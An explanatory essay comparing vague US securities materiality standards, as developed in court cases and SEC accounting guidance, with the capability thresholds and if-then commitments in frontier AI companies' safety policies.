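# Vague materiality thresholds in law and what they predict for AI capability triggers

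## What is a vague threshold, and what is an if-then commitment?

A vague threshold is a test with no fixed cut-off that determines whether a duty applies. US law has many. A company that sells shares must not mislead investors about a "material" fact. A federal agency must write a full environmental study before it goes ahead with a project whose effects are "significant". The sponsor of a medical device trial needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the trial starts if the device poses a "significant risk" to participants. The law doesn't define any of these words with a number, so someone has to judge the facts of each case. Since 2023 several companies that build advanced AI have written similar tests for themselves, promising stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous enough.

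Two texts show how closely legal materiality thresholds and AI capability triggers resemble each other. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, it is unlawful "to make any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling securities (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, attaches safeguards to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous exchanges, limits on who can bypass the filters, and security controls.

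The vague word largely determines what each threshold covers. Without "material", Rule 10b-5 would cover false statements about trivial facts, such as the colour of the office carpet, and without "significantly", Anthropic's threshold would cover any model that can explain what a chemistry textbook explains. Rule 10b-5 binds everyone who trades, while Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and can amend it.

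### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards by when their content is settled. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies in advance what is required. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", has to be interpreted by the driver on the road, and a judge may interpret it again after a crash. "Material" and "significantly help" are both standards.

The classic economic account of the choice comes from Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule usually costs more to create, because its author has to research the question and commit to an answer before any case arises. A standard is cheap to write and expensive to use. Everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it demands, often with paid advice, and a court that applies it has to do the work again. The balance therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose that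 a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, and that each use of the standard costs $10,000 more than a use of the rule (the figures are invented). The two break even at 100 uses. In general the rule is cheaper when

*n* × (*a*<sub>standard</sub> − *a*<sub>rule</sub>) > *w*<sub>rule</sub> − *w*<sub>standard</sub>

where *n* is the number of uses, *a* the cost of each use and *w* the cost of writing. Millions of drivers choose a speed every day, so a legislature does well to fix the number once. A question that arises a few times a decade, in a new form each time, rarely repays the effort.

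Kaplow also pointed out that rules have an advantage in compliance, because people are more likely to obey the law when they can find out cheaply, before they act, what it requires. He also distinguished the timing of a command from its level of detail. The common complaint that rules catch too much and too little applies to simple rules, since a rule can also include forty pages of exceptions. Standards can have the same problem if judges apply them crudely.

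By this reasoning, AI seems to suit standards, at least early on, because a small number of companies face the question, each only a few times a year, and about models that differ from the last ones. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reached much the same view about regulation. They recommended that governments start mostly with high-level principles and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves, since detailed rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

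Schuett and colleagues advised that regulators and outside parties should closely monitor how companies apply the principles. This condition matters a good deal for voluntary promises, because a standard without an overseer is not what they recommended. They explicitly assumed that developers' incentives do not line up with the public interest. Kaplow's calculation treats the costs of compliance as public knowledge, but an AI company knows far more than any outsider about what its model can do and what a delay would cost, and a standard lets it choose the reading that suits it.

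### The parts of a threshold, and how it drifts

Two thresholds with the same wording can work differently, depending on who applies them and what happens when they are crossed. Five parts of a threshold are therefore useful to compare: the word itself, the decider (whoever first says whether the threshold has been crossed), the evidence, the reviewer and the consequence.

Another securities rule resembles the AI promise more closely than Rule 10b-5 does. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies report important events. *More on Cybersecurity* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, explains that a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it was material. Because the company itself makes that determination, the SEC required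 it to do so "without unreasonable delay", to stop firms from never deciding. An SEC official (2024) later reminded companies that this requirement applies even if they have already disclosed the incident under another heading.

| Part | Cyber incidents: Form 8-K, Item 1.05, as adopted | Weapons help: Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "material" | "significantly help" |
| Decider | the company that suffered the incident | Anthropic |
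| Evidence | the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact | test results and a reasoned argument about risk |
| Reviewer | the SEC, and courts if a case reaches them | outside experts, for some of the company's risk reports |
| Consequence | a public filing within four business days | safeguards at least as strong as a set that Anthropic first activated in May 2025 |

In both columns the decider also bears the consequence, which gives it a reason to read the word narrowly. This arrangement is common. A federal agency that wants to build a road judges whether the road's effects are significant. The sponsor of a device trial makes the first judgment about risk, and a research ethics committee then checks it. The effect of the decider's interest depends largely on the reviewer, and the two columns differ most on this point.

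The cases a threshold catches can also change over the years, in three ways. Someone can rewrite the text. The text can stay the same while the people who apply it change their habits, as when an agency's staff begin to approve projects without the full study their predecessors would have done. Or the reviewers can become stricter or more lenient, as when a court that used to accept a two-page explanation starts to ask for the data behind it.

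Changes in practice are the hardest to detect, because an outsider needs a series of decisions made under the same wording and a way to compare the cases. Changes in review appear in published judgments, where there are courts to publish them, and tend to change practice too, because agencies and companies read the judgments and adjust. Changes to the wording itself are the easiest to see. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than Congress can rewrite a statute. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

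Some of those edits were small. In April 2026 Anthropic added what it called a "clearer definition" of one threshold, on AI that speeds up AI research, and said that the substance had not significantly changed. Other edits changed the company's commitments, which can alter the consequence of crossing a threshold even if the threshold's wording stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations.

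### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model reaches a stated ability (the capability threshold), stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. These commitments concern frontier models. Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model as newer ones overtake it.

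Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it can do, so after training it on enormous amounts of data, they run tests called capability evaluations. For weapons, these evaluations aim to measure uplift, which is how much more a person could do with the model than without it.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea the year before, gave the fullest early account in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still want to, but an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make the knowledge available to anyone who wanted it. He therefore proposed as a "tripwire" the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, to the point where the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Under his proposal, a developer whose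 model has that ability may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can remove its refusals.

The notes to Karnofsky's primer make its example commitment more precise. The malicious actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. But Karnofsky left the meaning of "catastrophically damaging" open, with the toll of Covid-19 as a reference point. This central term remained vague even though he wrote the commitment as an example, without any company's commercial or legal concerns to consider.

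How would anyone know that a model had reached the tripwire? The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that. Karnofsky described a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less direct:

- Participants attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans.
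- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises one group over a chat service. The transcripts show where advice helps most, and researchers turn them into quick automated tests.
- The model answers questions about biology and chemistry, or helps a person to answer them. This was the most common kind of evaluation when Karnofsky wrote.

The inexpensive tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so failing them is good evidence that a model would make a poor weapons adviser, but passing them does not show that it would make a good one. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out, and a model can score well because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposed leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof. He conceded that testers will probably never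 be able to rule out entirely that a model has the ability.

The result of an uplift experiment also depends on the comparison group. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. If the control group could use last year's models, each new model might add only a little, and the industry could pass a threshold over many small steps without any single model appearing to cross it.

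METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind, unlike the other two, had not yet specified which safeguards went with which threshold and would decide case by case, so both the "if" and the "then" in its framework were standards.

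Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this sort, and four more joined later. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Under the Seoul text, each company could set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors". By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

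### Why capabilities, and not dates or harms

Karnofsky presented the if-then commitment as a compromise between people who disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive. A promise to have safeguards ready by a certain date would have required them to agree on the timing. With an if-then commitment, people who expect the dangerous ability soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come can also sign because they expect the promise to require little beyond the testing.

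Although the aim is to prevent harm, harm itself makes a poor trigger for safeguards. If the first sign that a threshold has been crossed is an attack, the safeguards come too late, and some of them, such as security against skilled thieves, take a long time to build. Using estimates of future harm as the trigger would avoid this delay, but such estimates need evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body that includes the leading developers, compares AI with aviation. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but no such records exist for AI.

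The one trigger that anyone could measure was the amount of computing power used in training. In Kaplow's terms, a compute threshold is a rule, and like other simple rules it can miss dangerous cases and catch harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms may let developers build a dangerous model with less computation than expected, while some very large models are harmless. Capabilities were a compromise, since they are more closely tied to the danger than computing power is and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum acknowledges that they are still an indirect proxy, because the same capability can lead to more or less damage depending on how people use the system.

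That case depends on measuring capabilities well enough to tell whether a model has crossed the line. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that the preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

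## How do US courts decide what is material to an investor?

US courts have applied a similarly vague standard in securities law for half a century. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably regard it as important, and the Supreme Court has never put a number on either "probably" or "important". The company makes the first judgment about what is material when it decides what to publish. If its share price later falls, investors who lost money can sue, and a judge reviews the company's choice in stages. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the investors' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. If the suit survives, the investors can demand internal documents. The judge may then rule without a trial (summary judgment) if a reasonable jury could reach only one conclusion from the evidence.

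Under Rule 10b-5, the investors must also prove, among other things, that a statement was false or misleading and that the company acted with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or a state of mind close to it.

### "Would" and "might"

The modern definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family, and five of National's nominees joined TSC's board of ten. The board then agreed, with those nominees abstaining, to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal in a joint statement to shareholders, who approved it. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or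 that the investment bank that had endorsed the terms as fair had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25.

The appeals court ruled for Northway without a trial, on the basis that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low. Managers who could be liable for omitting anything that might matter would protect themselves by disclosing everything, and would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court therefore required a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. Northway had to prove that the fact would have carried real weight, even if it would not have changed anyone's vote. The Court also described such a fact as one that would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information"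 that shareholders had.

The Court decided part of the case by considering the total mix of information. The statement had already disclosed the 34% stake, the five directors and the jobs those directors held at National. Given this, the Court could not say that the chairman's name was so important that reasonable people would have to agree it was material.

The question about the warrants was harder. At the prices listed in the statement, the owner of an ordinary TSC share trading at $13.25 would receive securities worth $16.19, a premium of 22%. The appeals court calculated that the premium shrank to 2% with the warrants at $3.50. The companies replied that news of the deal had already raised TSC's share price. They said the premium was 14% against the prices of early October, when they had agreed the terms, even with the warrants at $3.50. Nobody disputed the prices, only what a shareholder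 would have inferred from them, and the Court left that question for trial. It described such questions as "delicate assessments" for the trier of fact, usually a jury. A judge could declare an omission material without a trial only if it was "so obviously important" that reasonable minds could not differ.

### Merger talks: probability and magnitude

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this definition to Rule 10b-5 and applied it to a merger that might never happen. Officers and directors of Basic, a manufacturer, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or that it knew of anything to explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing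 that the denials had kept the share price too low.

The trial judge ruled for Basic because the talks had not been reasonably certain to lead to an agreement in principle when Basic denied them. The appeals court reversed, holding that the talks became material once Basic denied them, because their existence made the denials false. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. Under the appeals court's approach, every false denial would be material, however trivial its subject.

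Basic asked the Court to adopt a fixed rule that some appeals courts already used, under which merger talks become material only once the parties agree on the price and structure of the deal. Supporters of the rule argued that news of early talks could mislead investors, since many talks collapse, and that secrecy helps companies reach a deal. The Court answered the first point by quoting an appeals judge, who wrote that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot grasp that mergers are risky. It considered secrecy irrelevant because the case was about whether Basic's statements were accurate, and the law had not required Basic to announce the talks. Supporters also said that a fixed rule is easier to follow. The Court agreed, but replied that any test that makes a single event decisive will cover too much or too little. Under the proposed rule, a company could have lied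 about a probable merger until the parties agreed on price and structure.

The Court replaced the fixed rule with a test from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 appeals decision about a mining company's ore discovery. The test decides whether an uncertain event is material by balancing its "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude" for the company. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between senior people are evidence of a deal's probability, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of its magnitude. The Court added that no event short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make it material.

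Suppose that merger talks have a 10% chance of producing a deal worth 40% of a firm's value. If *p* is the probability and *m* the magnitude, the expected effect is

*p* × *m* = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4% of the firm's value.

| Event (invented figures) | Probability | Effect if it happens | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger talks, early stage | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| The same talks, later | 50% | 40% | 20% |
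| Loss of a large customer | 80% | 5% | 4% |

The test does not set how large an expected effect must be to count as material, so a lawyer could not tell the firm whether 4% is enough. The Court said to balance probability and magnitude, but did not say to multiply them. It also endorsed an earlier judge's remark that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, "to-wit, its death", so takeover talks can become material early even though most fail. A judge who followed that remark might well find the early talks material and the probable loss of the customer immaterial, although the expected effects are equal. The probability is also a matter of opinion. In October 1977 Basic's directors could only guess how likely a merger was, while a jury estimating this years later would know that the merger had gone through.

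The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Basic's talks had been material. It quoted with approval an advisory committee that had studied the question for the SEC in 1977. The committee called certainty about materiality "illusory and unrealistic" and advised the SEC to keep judging materiality case by case.

### Side effects without statistical significance

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected another proposed fixed rule in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a zinc-based nasal spray and gel. The investors who sued alleged that the product brought in about 70% of the company's sales, and that from 1999 doctors and researchers had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. By September 2003, a doctor at the University of Colorado had seen ten such patients and planned to present the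 findings at a medical conference. Matrixx warned him that he did not have permission to use its name or product names, and he deleted the references to Zicam from his poster.

That October Matrixx told investors that Zicam was "poised for growth" and forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, a figure it later raised to 80%. In a November filing it warned that product liability claims could hurt the business, but did not disclose that two users had already sued.

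Matrixx argued that reports of side effects are immaterial unless they are statistically significant, meaning there are more of them than chance would plausibly produce. The argument has some force, because colds can dull the sense of smell and some users would report the problem even if the product were harmless. A company that sells medicine to millions of people also receives complaints of every kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), the trial judge dismissed the suit because the investors had not alleged that Matrixx knew of a "definitive and statistically significant link". The appeals court reversed. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) noted that three other federal appeals courts had sided with drug companies on the issue.

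The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the investors. It reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors may reasonably do so too, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. But the Court also held that the mere existence of reports is not enough. "Something more is needed", and it can come from the reports' source, content and context. In this case, the New York Times reported, it came from information that three medical professionals and researchers provided about more than ten patients.

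The Court was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and it assumed that the allegations were true. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* points out that the Court also gave weight to Zicam's share of the company's sales. That share matters under the probability-magnitude test because a 10% chance of losing a product with 70% of sales is an expected loss of 7% of sales, while the same chance of losing a product with 2% of sales is an expected loss of only 0.2%.

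After *Matrixx*, inconclusive evidence can be material, so a company risks liability if it calls its product harmless while it waits for proof. AI developers often have only inconclusive evidence about what their models can do. But the securities rule governs what a company tells its investors, and it did not oblige Matrixx to change its spray.

### The case for fixed rules

The Supreme Court has continued to resist bright-line rules. In *Omnicare* (2015) it refused to hold that investors can infer only the speaker's belief from a statement of opinion. Coates, a legal scholar who studied the Court's securities decisions under Chief Justice Roberts, also found this resistance.

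One reason to avoid a bright-line test, besides those the Court gave in *Basic*, is that people exploit a line once they know where it is. After *Matrixx*, WilmerHale quoted a lawyer for investors, Christopher Keller, who said that any bright-line test invites people "to game the system". Keller's clients benefit from a flexible test, but his point doesn't depend on that. It is especially strong for a fraud rule, because a misplaced line there permits lies, while one in a filing requirement leads to some missing paperwork.

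Companies have a serious argument for a rule instead of a vague standard, and Kaplow's economics supports part of it. Thousands of listed companies decide every quarter what to disclose, and a question that comes up so often is normally a good candidate for a rule. Rose gives the fullest treatment in *The “Reasonable Investor” of Federal Securities Law* (2017), which compares the reasonable investor with the "reasonable person" of accident law. Jurors know from experience how a careful person drives, but few know how a careful investor reads a merger statement. They therefore need expert witnesses, and companies cannot rely on common sense to predict the verdict.

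Securities suits also put much more money at risk than most accident cases. In *Basic*, the Court also ruled that investors who traded at the market price can be presumed to have relied on the company's public statements. Thousands of shareholders could then sue together without each proving that they had read anything. Rose cites figures showing that settlements of securities class actions averaged more than $5 billion a year over a decade. Companies say this risk forces them to settle even weak suits, and that a fixed rule would let judges dismiss those suits at the start. Without a fixed rule, executives may publish trivia for fear of omitting something, or withhold useful information for fear that a court will call it misleading.

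Securities class actions almost never go to trial, though trials might make the standard clearer over time. Of nearly 5,000 filed between the end of 1995 and 2016, 21 went to trial. In another count that Rose cites, of suits filed from 1997 to 2016, courts dismissed 42% before trial, the parties settled 48%, and most of the remaining 10% were still open. In practice, judges reading complaints and lawyers negotiating settlements make the "delicate assessments" that the Court reserved for juries in *TSC*.

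Rose nevertheless opposes fixed rules, because they would create loopholes for fraud and nobody can measure whether the added certainty would be worth it. Congress also made weak suits harder to pursue in 1995 by requiring investors to plead detailed facts about scienter and denying them access to internal documents until a judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. These changes weaken the case for fixed rules as a way to dismiss weak suits early, but they do little to help an executive know whether a fact is material before publishing.

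### How lower courts narrow the standard

Trial and appeals judges have dealt with the pressure in their own way. They quote the *TSC* definition and then apply narrower doctrines that let them declare a statement "immaterial as a matter of law", which ends the claim without a jury. The main ones are:

- **Puffery.** Reasonable investors ignore vague or boastful sales talk. A company that describes its momentum as "very strong", as Matrixx did, can try this defence, though it would not cover a specific denial of a known risk.
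- **"Bespeaks caution".** A forecast is immaterial if the company surrounded it with enough warnings about what might go wrong.
- **Truth on the market.** A false statement does not matter if professional traders already knew the truth, because the share price would have reflected it.
- **Small amounts.** WilmerHale lists decisions in which courts found errors immaterial at 1% of assets, 2% of assets and 2.8% of earnings. Another appeals court, in 2011, rejected a "formulaic" approach and treated the accountants' 5% rule of thumb as only a starting place.
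- **No price movement.** Some courts reason that if the share price did not react to the truth, investors did not care about it.

Several of these come close to the fixed rules that the Supreme Court rejects. In *TSC*, the Court said that a judge may decide without a trial that an omission is material if its importance is obvious enough. Lower courts apply the same reasoning in reverse, dismissing claims over statements they find obviously unimportant before either side has produced evidence. The threshold has changed in practice, although courts still quote the same definition. The Supreme Court corrects these changes only occasionally. Several appeals courts had adopted the agreement-in-principle test before *Basic* rejected it, and three circuits had supported the statistical test before *Matrixx* rejected that.

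In *How Do Judges Maximize?*, Bainbridge and Gulati (2002) measured how often judges dismiss cases on materiality. In their sample of 100 cases, judges decided 91 on a motion to dismiss, and in 64 of those (70%) they ruled for the company on materiality. Bainbridge and Gulati found this "suspicious", since judges usually write in the same opinions that materiality is rarely a question for this stage. They attribute the pattern to judges using rules of thumb to avoid analysing complicated cases in full.

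Padfield's *Immaterial Lies* (2010) reports two other counts that make materiality look less dominant. In a 2006 article, David Hoffman found that courts dismissed claims for presumed immateriality in half of the opinions that considered the question. In 2009, Stephen Choi and Adam Pritchard ranked materiality fifth among the grounds for dismissal. Padfield points out that it rises to second, behind scienter, if one adds puffery and the statutory protection for forecasts, which Choi and Pritchard listed separately.

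The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A judge can dismiss a suit for several reasons, so some of the 64 rulings may have rested on other grounds as well as materiality. All three studies also predate *Matrixx*, which gave investors a better answer to some of these arguments. The studies do support the narrower conclusion that in the 2000s judges regularly decided materiality without a trial, although the Supreme Court had described it as a question for the jury.

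### Do judges know what investors think?

Critics object that these judges are guessing. A judge who calls a statement puffery is making a claim about how investors behave, usually without evidence about investors. Padfield proposes surveying investors. Courts already accept surveys in false-advertising cases, where they must also decide whether a misleading claim mattered to its audience, and Padfield sees no good reason to treat investors differently.

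Anyone surveying investors about materiality would first need to decide which investors to ask. Padfield found that the reasonable investors described in the cases range from "sophisticated" to "naïve". Rose finds that most scholars infer from the cases a rational amateur with a basic grasp of finance, and that few people are happy with the choice. Some argue that professional traders should be the model, since their trades set the price. Others cite psychological research showing that real investors are often emotional and misjudge probabilities. Even if a survey found that a chief executive's boasts swayed most small shareholders, a court could hold that a reasonable investor would have ignored the boasts. The word "reasonable" lets a judge hold investors to a standard that many of them do not meet, and a survey cannot show whether that standard is fair.

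Share prices avoid some of this difficulty, because they reflect what people did with their money. In *Matrixx*, they are evidence against the trial judge's decision to dismiss the suit. When a news agency reported on 30 January 2004 that the FDA was looking into complaints about Zicam, a Matrixx cold medicine, the company's shares fell by 12%, from $13.55 to $11.97. Matrixx then publicly denied any link between Zicam and loss of smell. The shares had recovered to $13.40 when the television programme *Good Morning America* reported the research and the lawsuits, and they fell by 26% in a day, to $9.94. Investors evidently cared about the link, though nobody had shown it to be statistically significant.

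Even so, the fall does not prove that the ten patients alone were material in October 2003. By February the market was also reacting to a regulator's interest, lawsuits and national publicity that could frighten customers. Price evidence can also fail to reveal a material lie, because a false denial often keeps the price where it is, as the investors alleged in *Basic*. According to the Cato Institute's *Securities Litigation after Amgen*, a misstatement can be material in law even if it never affects the market price.

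The best defence of judges who guess at materiality is that almost no suits reach a jury. If a judge declines to guess, the parties usually enter settlement talks, where the size of the possible damages can matter more than the importance of the fact. A rough judgment by someone with no stake in the outcome may be better. Padfield accepts that courts need a way to dispose of frivolous suits but thinks they can use scienter and the other elements of fraud to do so, without judges repeatedly telling executives that particular lies do not matter.

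Rose would keep the early decision but base it on better evidence. Congress or the SEC would first define who the reasonable investor is. Investors would then have to prove materiality to a judge, with expert testimony, before they could sue as a class. Requiring that proof would take a new statute, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that investors do not have to prove materiality at that stage.

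## How do companies judge materiality for themselves?

Most decisions about materiality never reach a court. When a company finds an error in its old accounts, or discovers that hackers have been in its network, its own managers decide whether it is material. An auditor may have to agree, and the SEC may ask questions later, but usually nobody sues. The managers should apply the Supreme Court's test of what a reasonable investor would think important, but they do so in private and often when judging their own mistakes.

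Outsiders can check these judgments for accounting errors and cyberattacks because companies have made enough public filings about both. Companies seem to have called too few accounting errors material. In early 2024, however, they reported many cyberattacks as material even though they had not found them to be.

### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants have long used the rule of thumb that an error changing profit by less than 5% is immaterial, unless something egregious lies behind it, such as theft by senior managers. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) cites a survey of audit firms' manuals in which six of the eight largest firms expected, suggested or required 5% of pre-tax income as the overall limit. The manuals set a lower limit for errors the auditor has found, between 50% and 90% of the overall limit, which leaves room for undetected errors. For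 a company with pre-tax income of $60 million, the overall limit would be $3 million and the lower one between $1.5 million and $2.7 million.

Auditors do not follow the shortcut as closely as the manuals suggest. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper used data from the US audit regulator to study the limits auditors actually set. These limits varied with the size of a company's income, revenues and assets, and were not simply 5% of income.

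According to the SEC, some companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings by the late 1990s. Its staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999), which sets out how they read the law but is not a rule. The staff did not object to 5% as "an initial step", but wrote that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

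The bulletin's example is a company whose errors add up to a 4% overstatement of net income, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor reason that no item is off by more than 5%, so the accounts don't need correcting. The staff disagrees. To see why, suppose in an invented case that the company has 100 million shares and really earned $50 million, and analysts had forecast 52 cents a share.

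| | True result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $50 million | $52 million |
| Earnings per share | 50 cents | 52 cents |
| Analysts' forecast | 52 cents | 52 cents |
| Outcome | missed by 2 cents | met |

The error is (52 − 50) / 50 = 4%, so it is immaterial under the shortcut. Under SAB 99 it could well be material, because it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, one of nine factors the staff lists. If analysts had forecast 45 cents, the company would have beaten the forecast even without the error, and the same $2 million might not matter. Other factors include whether the error turns a loss into a profit, masks a change in a trend, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, increases managers' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction.

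The staff also said that companies must consider errors together as well as one by one. A company cannot excuse a material overstatement of revenue by pointing to an equal overstatement of expenses that leaves profit unchanged. Nor can it assume that a small misstatement is immaterial if it was made on purpose, since managers who deliberately shift earnings by two cents presumably expect investors to care. A deliberate misstatement may be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because a separate law requires companies to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail".

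On the 25th anniversary of SAB 99, Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts saw no need to change the guidance, though companies might need better training in how to apply it.

### Quiet corrections and public ones

If a company finds a material error in accounts it has already published, it must restate them and tell investors, on Form 8-K, to stop relying on the old ones (a "Big R" restatement). If the error was immaterial to the old accounts, the company can revise the past figures in its next accounts and explain the change in a footnote (a "little r" restatement). Or it can put the whole correction into the current year's profit (a catch-up adjustment).

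Little r restatements suit errors that build up slowly. Suppose a company earning $50 million a year overstates its profit by $1 million a year for five years. Each year is off by only 2%, but correcting the whole error in the sixth year would cut that year's profit by $5 million, or 10%. The company therefore revises the five earlier years instead.

A Big R restatement can lower a company's share price and lead to lawsuits and questions from regulators. At some companies it has also triggered a clawback, where executives must repay bonuses they earned on the wrong figures. So the managers who decide whether an error is material may lose money if they decide that it is.

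In March 2022, Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, reported in *Assessing Materiality* that little r restatements had risen from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, citing Audit Analytics' *2020 Financial Restatements* (2021). Some of the analyses that companies had shown the SEC's staff seemed biased towards finding errors immaterial. Companies argued that investors did not use the accounts in question, that other companies had made the same mistake, or that one error offset another. Some argued that a large error was immaterial because of its context, reversing SAB 99's explanation of how context can make a small error material. Munter was not persuaded, and warned that companies could use the argument about investors not using the accounts to claim that many errors in old accounts could never be material, however large.

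There is a more innocent explanation. The total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020, and Munter noted that some people credit better internal controls and better audits. If companies make fewer serious errors, the quiet share rises even though nobody has bent a judgment. RSM, an accounting firm, gives figures that support this. Leaving aside a one-off wave of corrections by shell companies, there were roughly 340 restatements in 2021, about 80% below the peak in 2006. That puts the peak at around 1,700. If 35% of those were little r, as in 2005, the rough numbers are:

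| | 2006 (estimate) | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Big R | 1,100 | 80 |
| Little r | 600 | 260 |

Relabelling alone would have increased the number of quiet corrections, but on this estimate that number fell by more than half, so errors probably did become rarer or smaller. The guidance also changed in 2006, when the SEC's staff told companies to measure the accumulated error as well as each year's share of it, and allowed little r restatements where only the accumulated error was large. Some of the growth after 2005 may reflect companies using that option.

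### Do incentives affect the choice?

Totals cannot show whether companies judged individual errors honestly. *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (Thompson, 2023) compared little r corrections with the SEC's guidance and common numerical benchmarks, and found that 29% met at least one criterion for materiality. Companies were 15% to 29% more likely to report these suspect corrections when their managers faced a clawback for a Big R restatement. The effect was especially clear when the clawback applied even without misconduct and when the correction significantly reduced earlier profits.

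This is good evidence that pay affects some decisions, but not that most quiet corrections are disguised Big R restatements. The other 71% met none of the criteria, as one would expect if errors had become smaller. Meeting one criterion doesn't prove that an error was material, since SAB 99 calls for a judgment on all the facts. An earlier draft, which Thompson summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), put the suspect share higher, at 45%.

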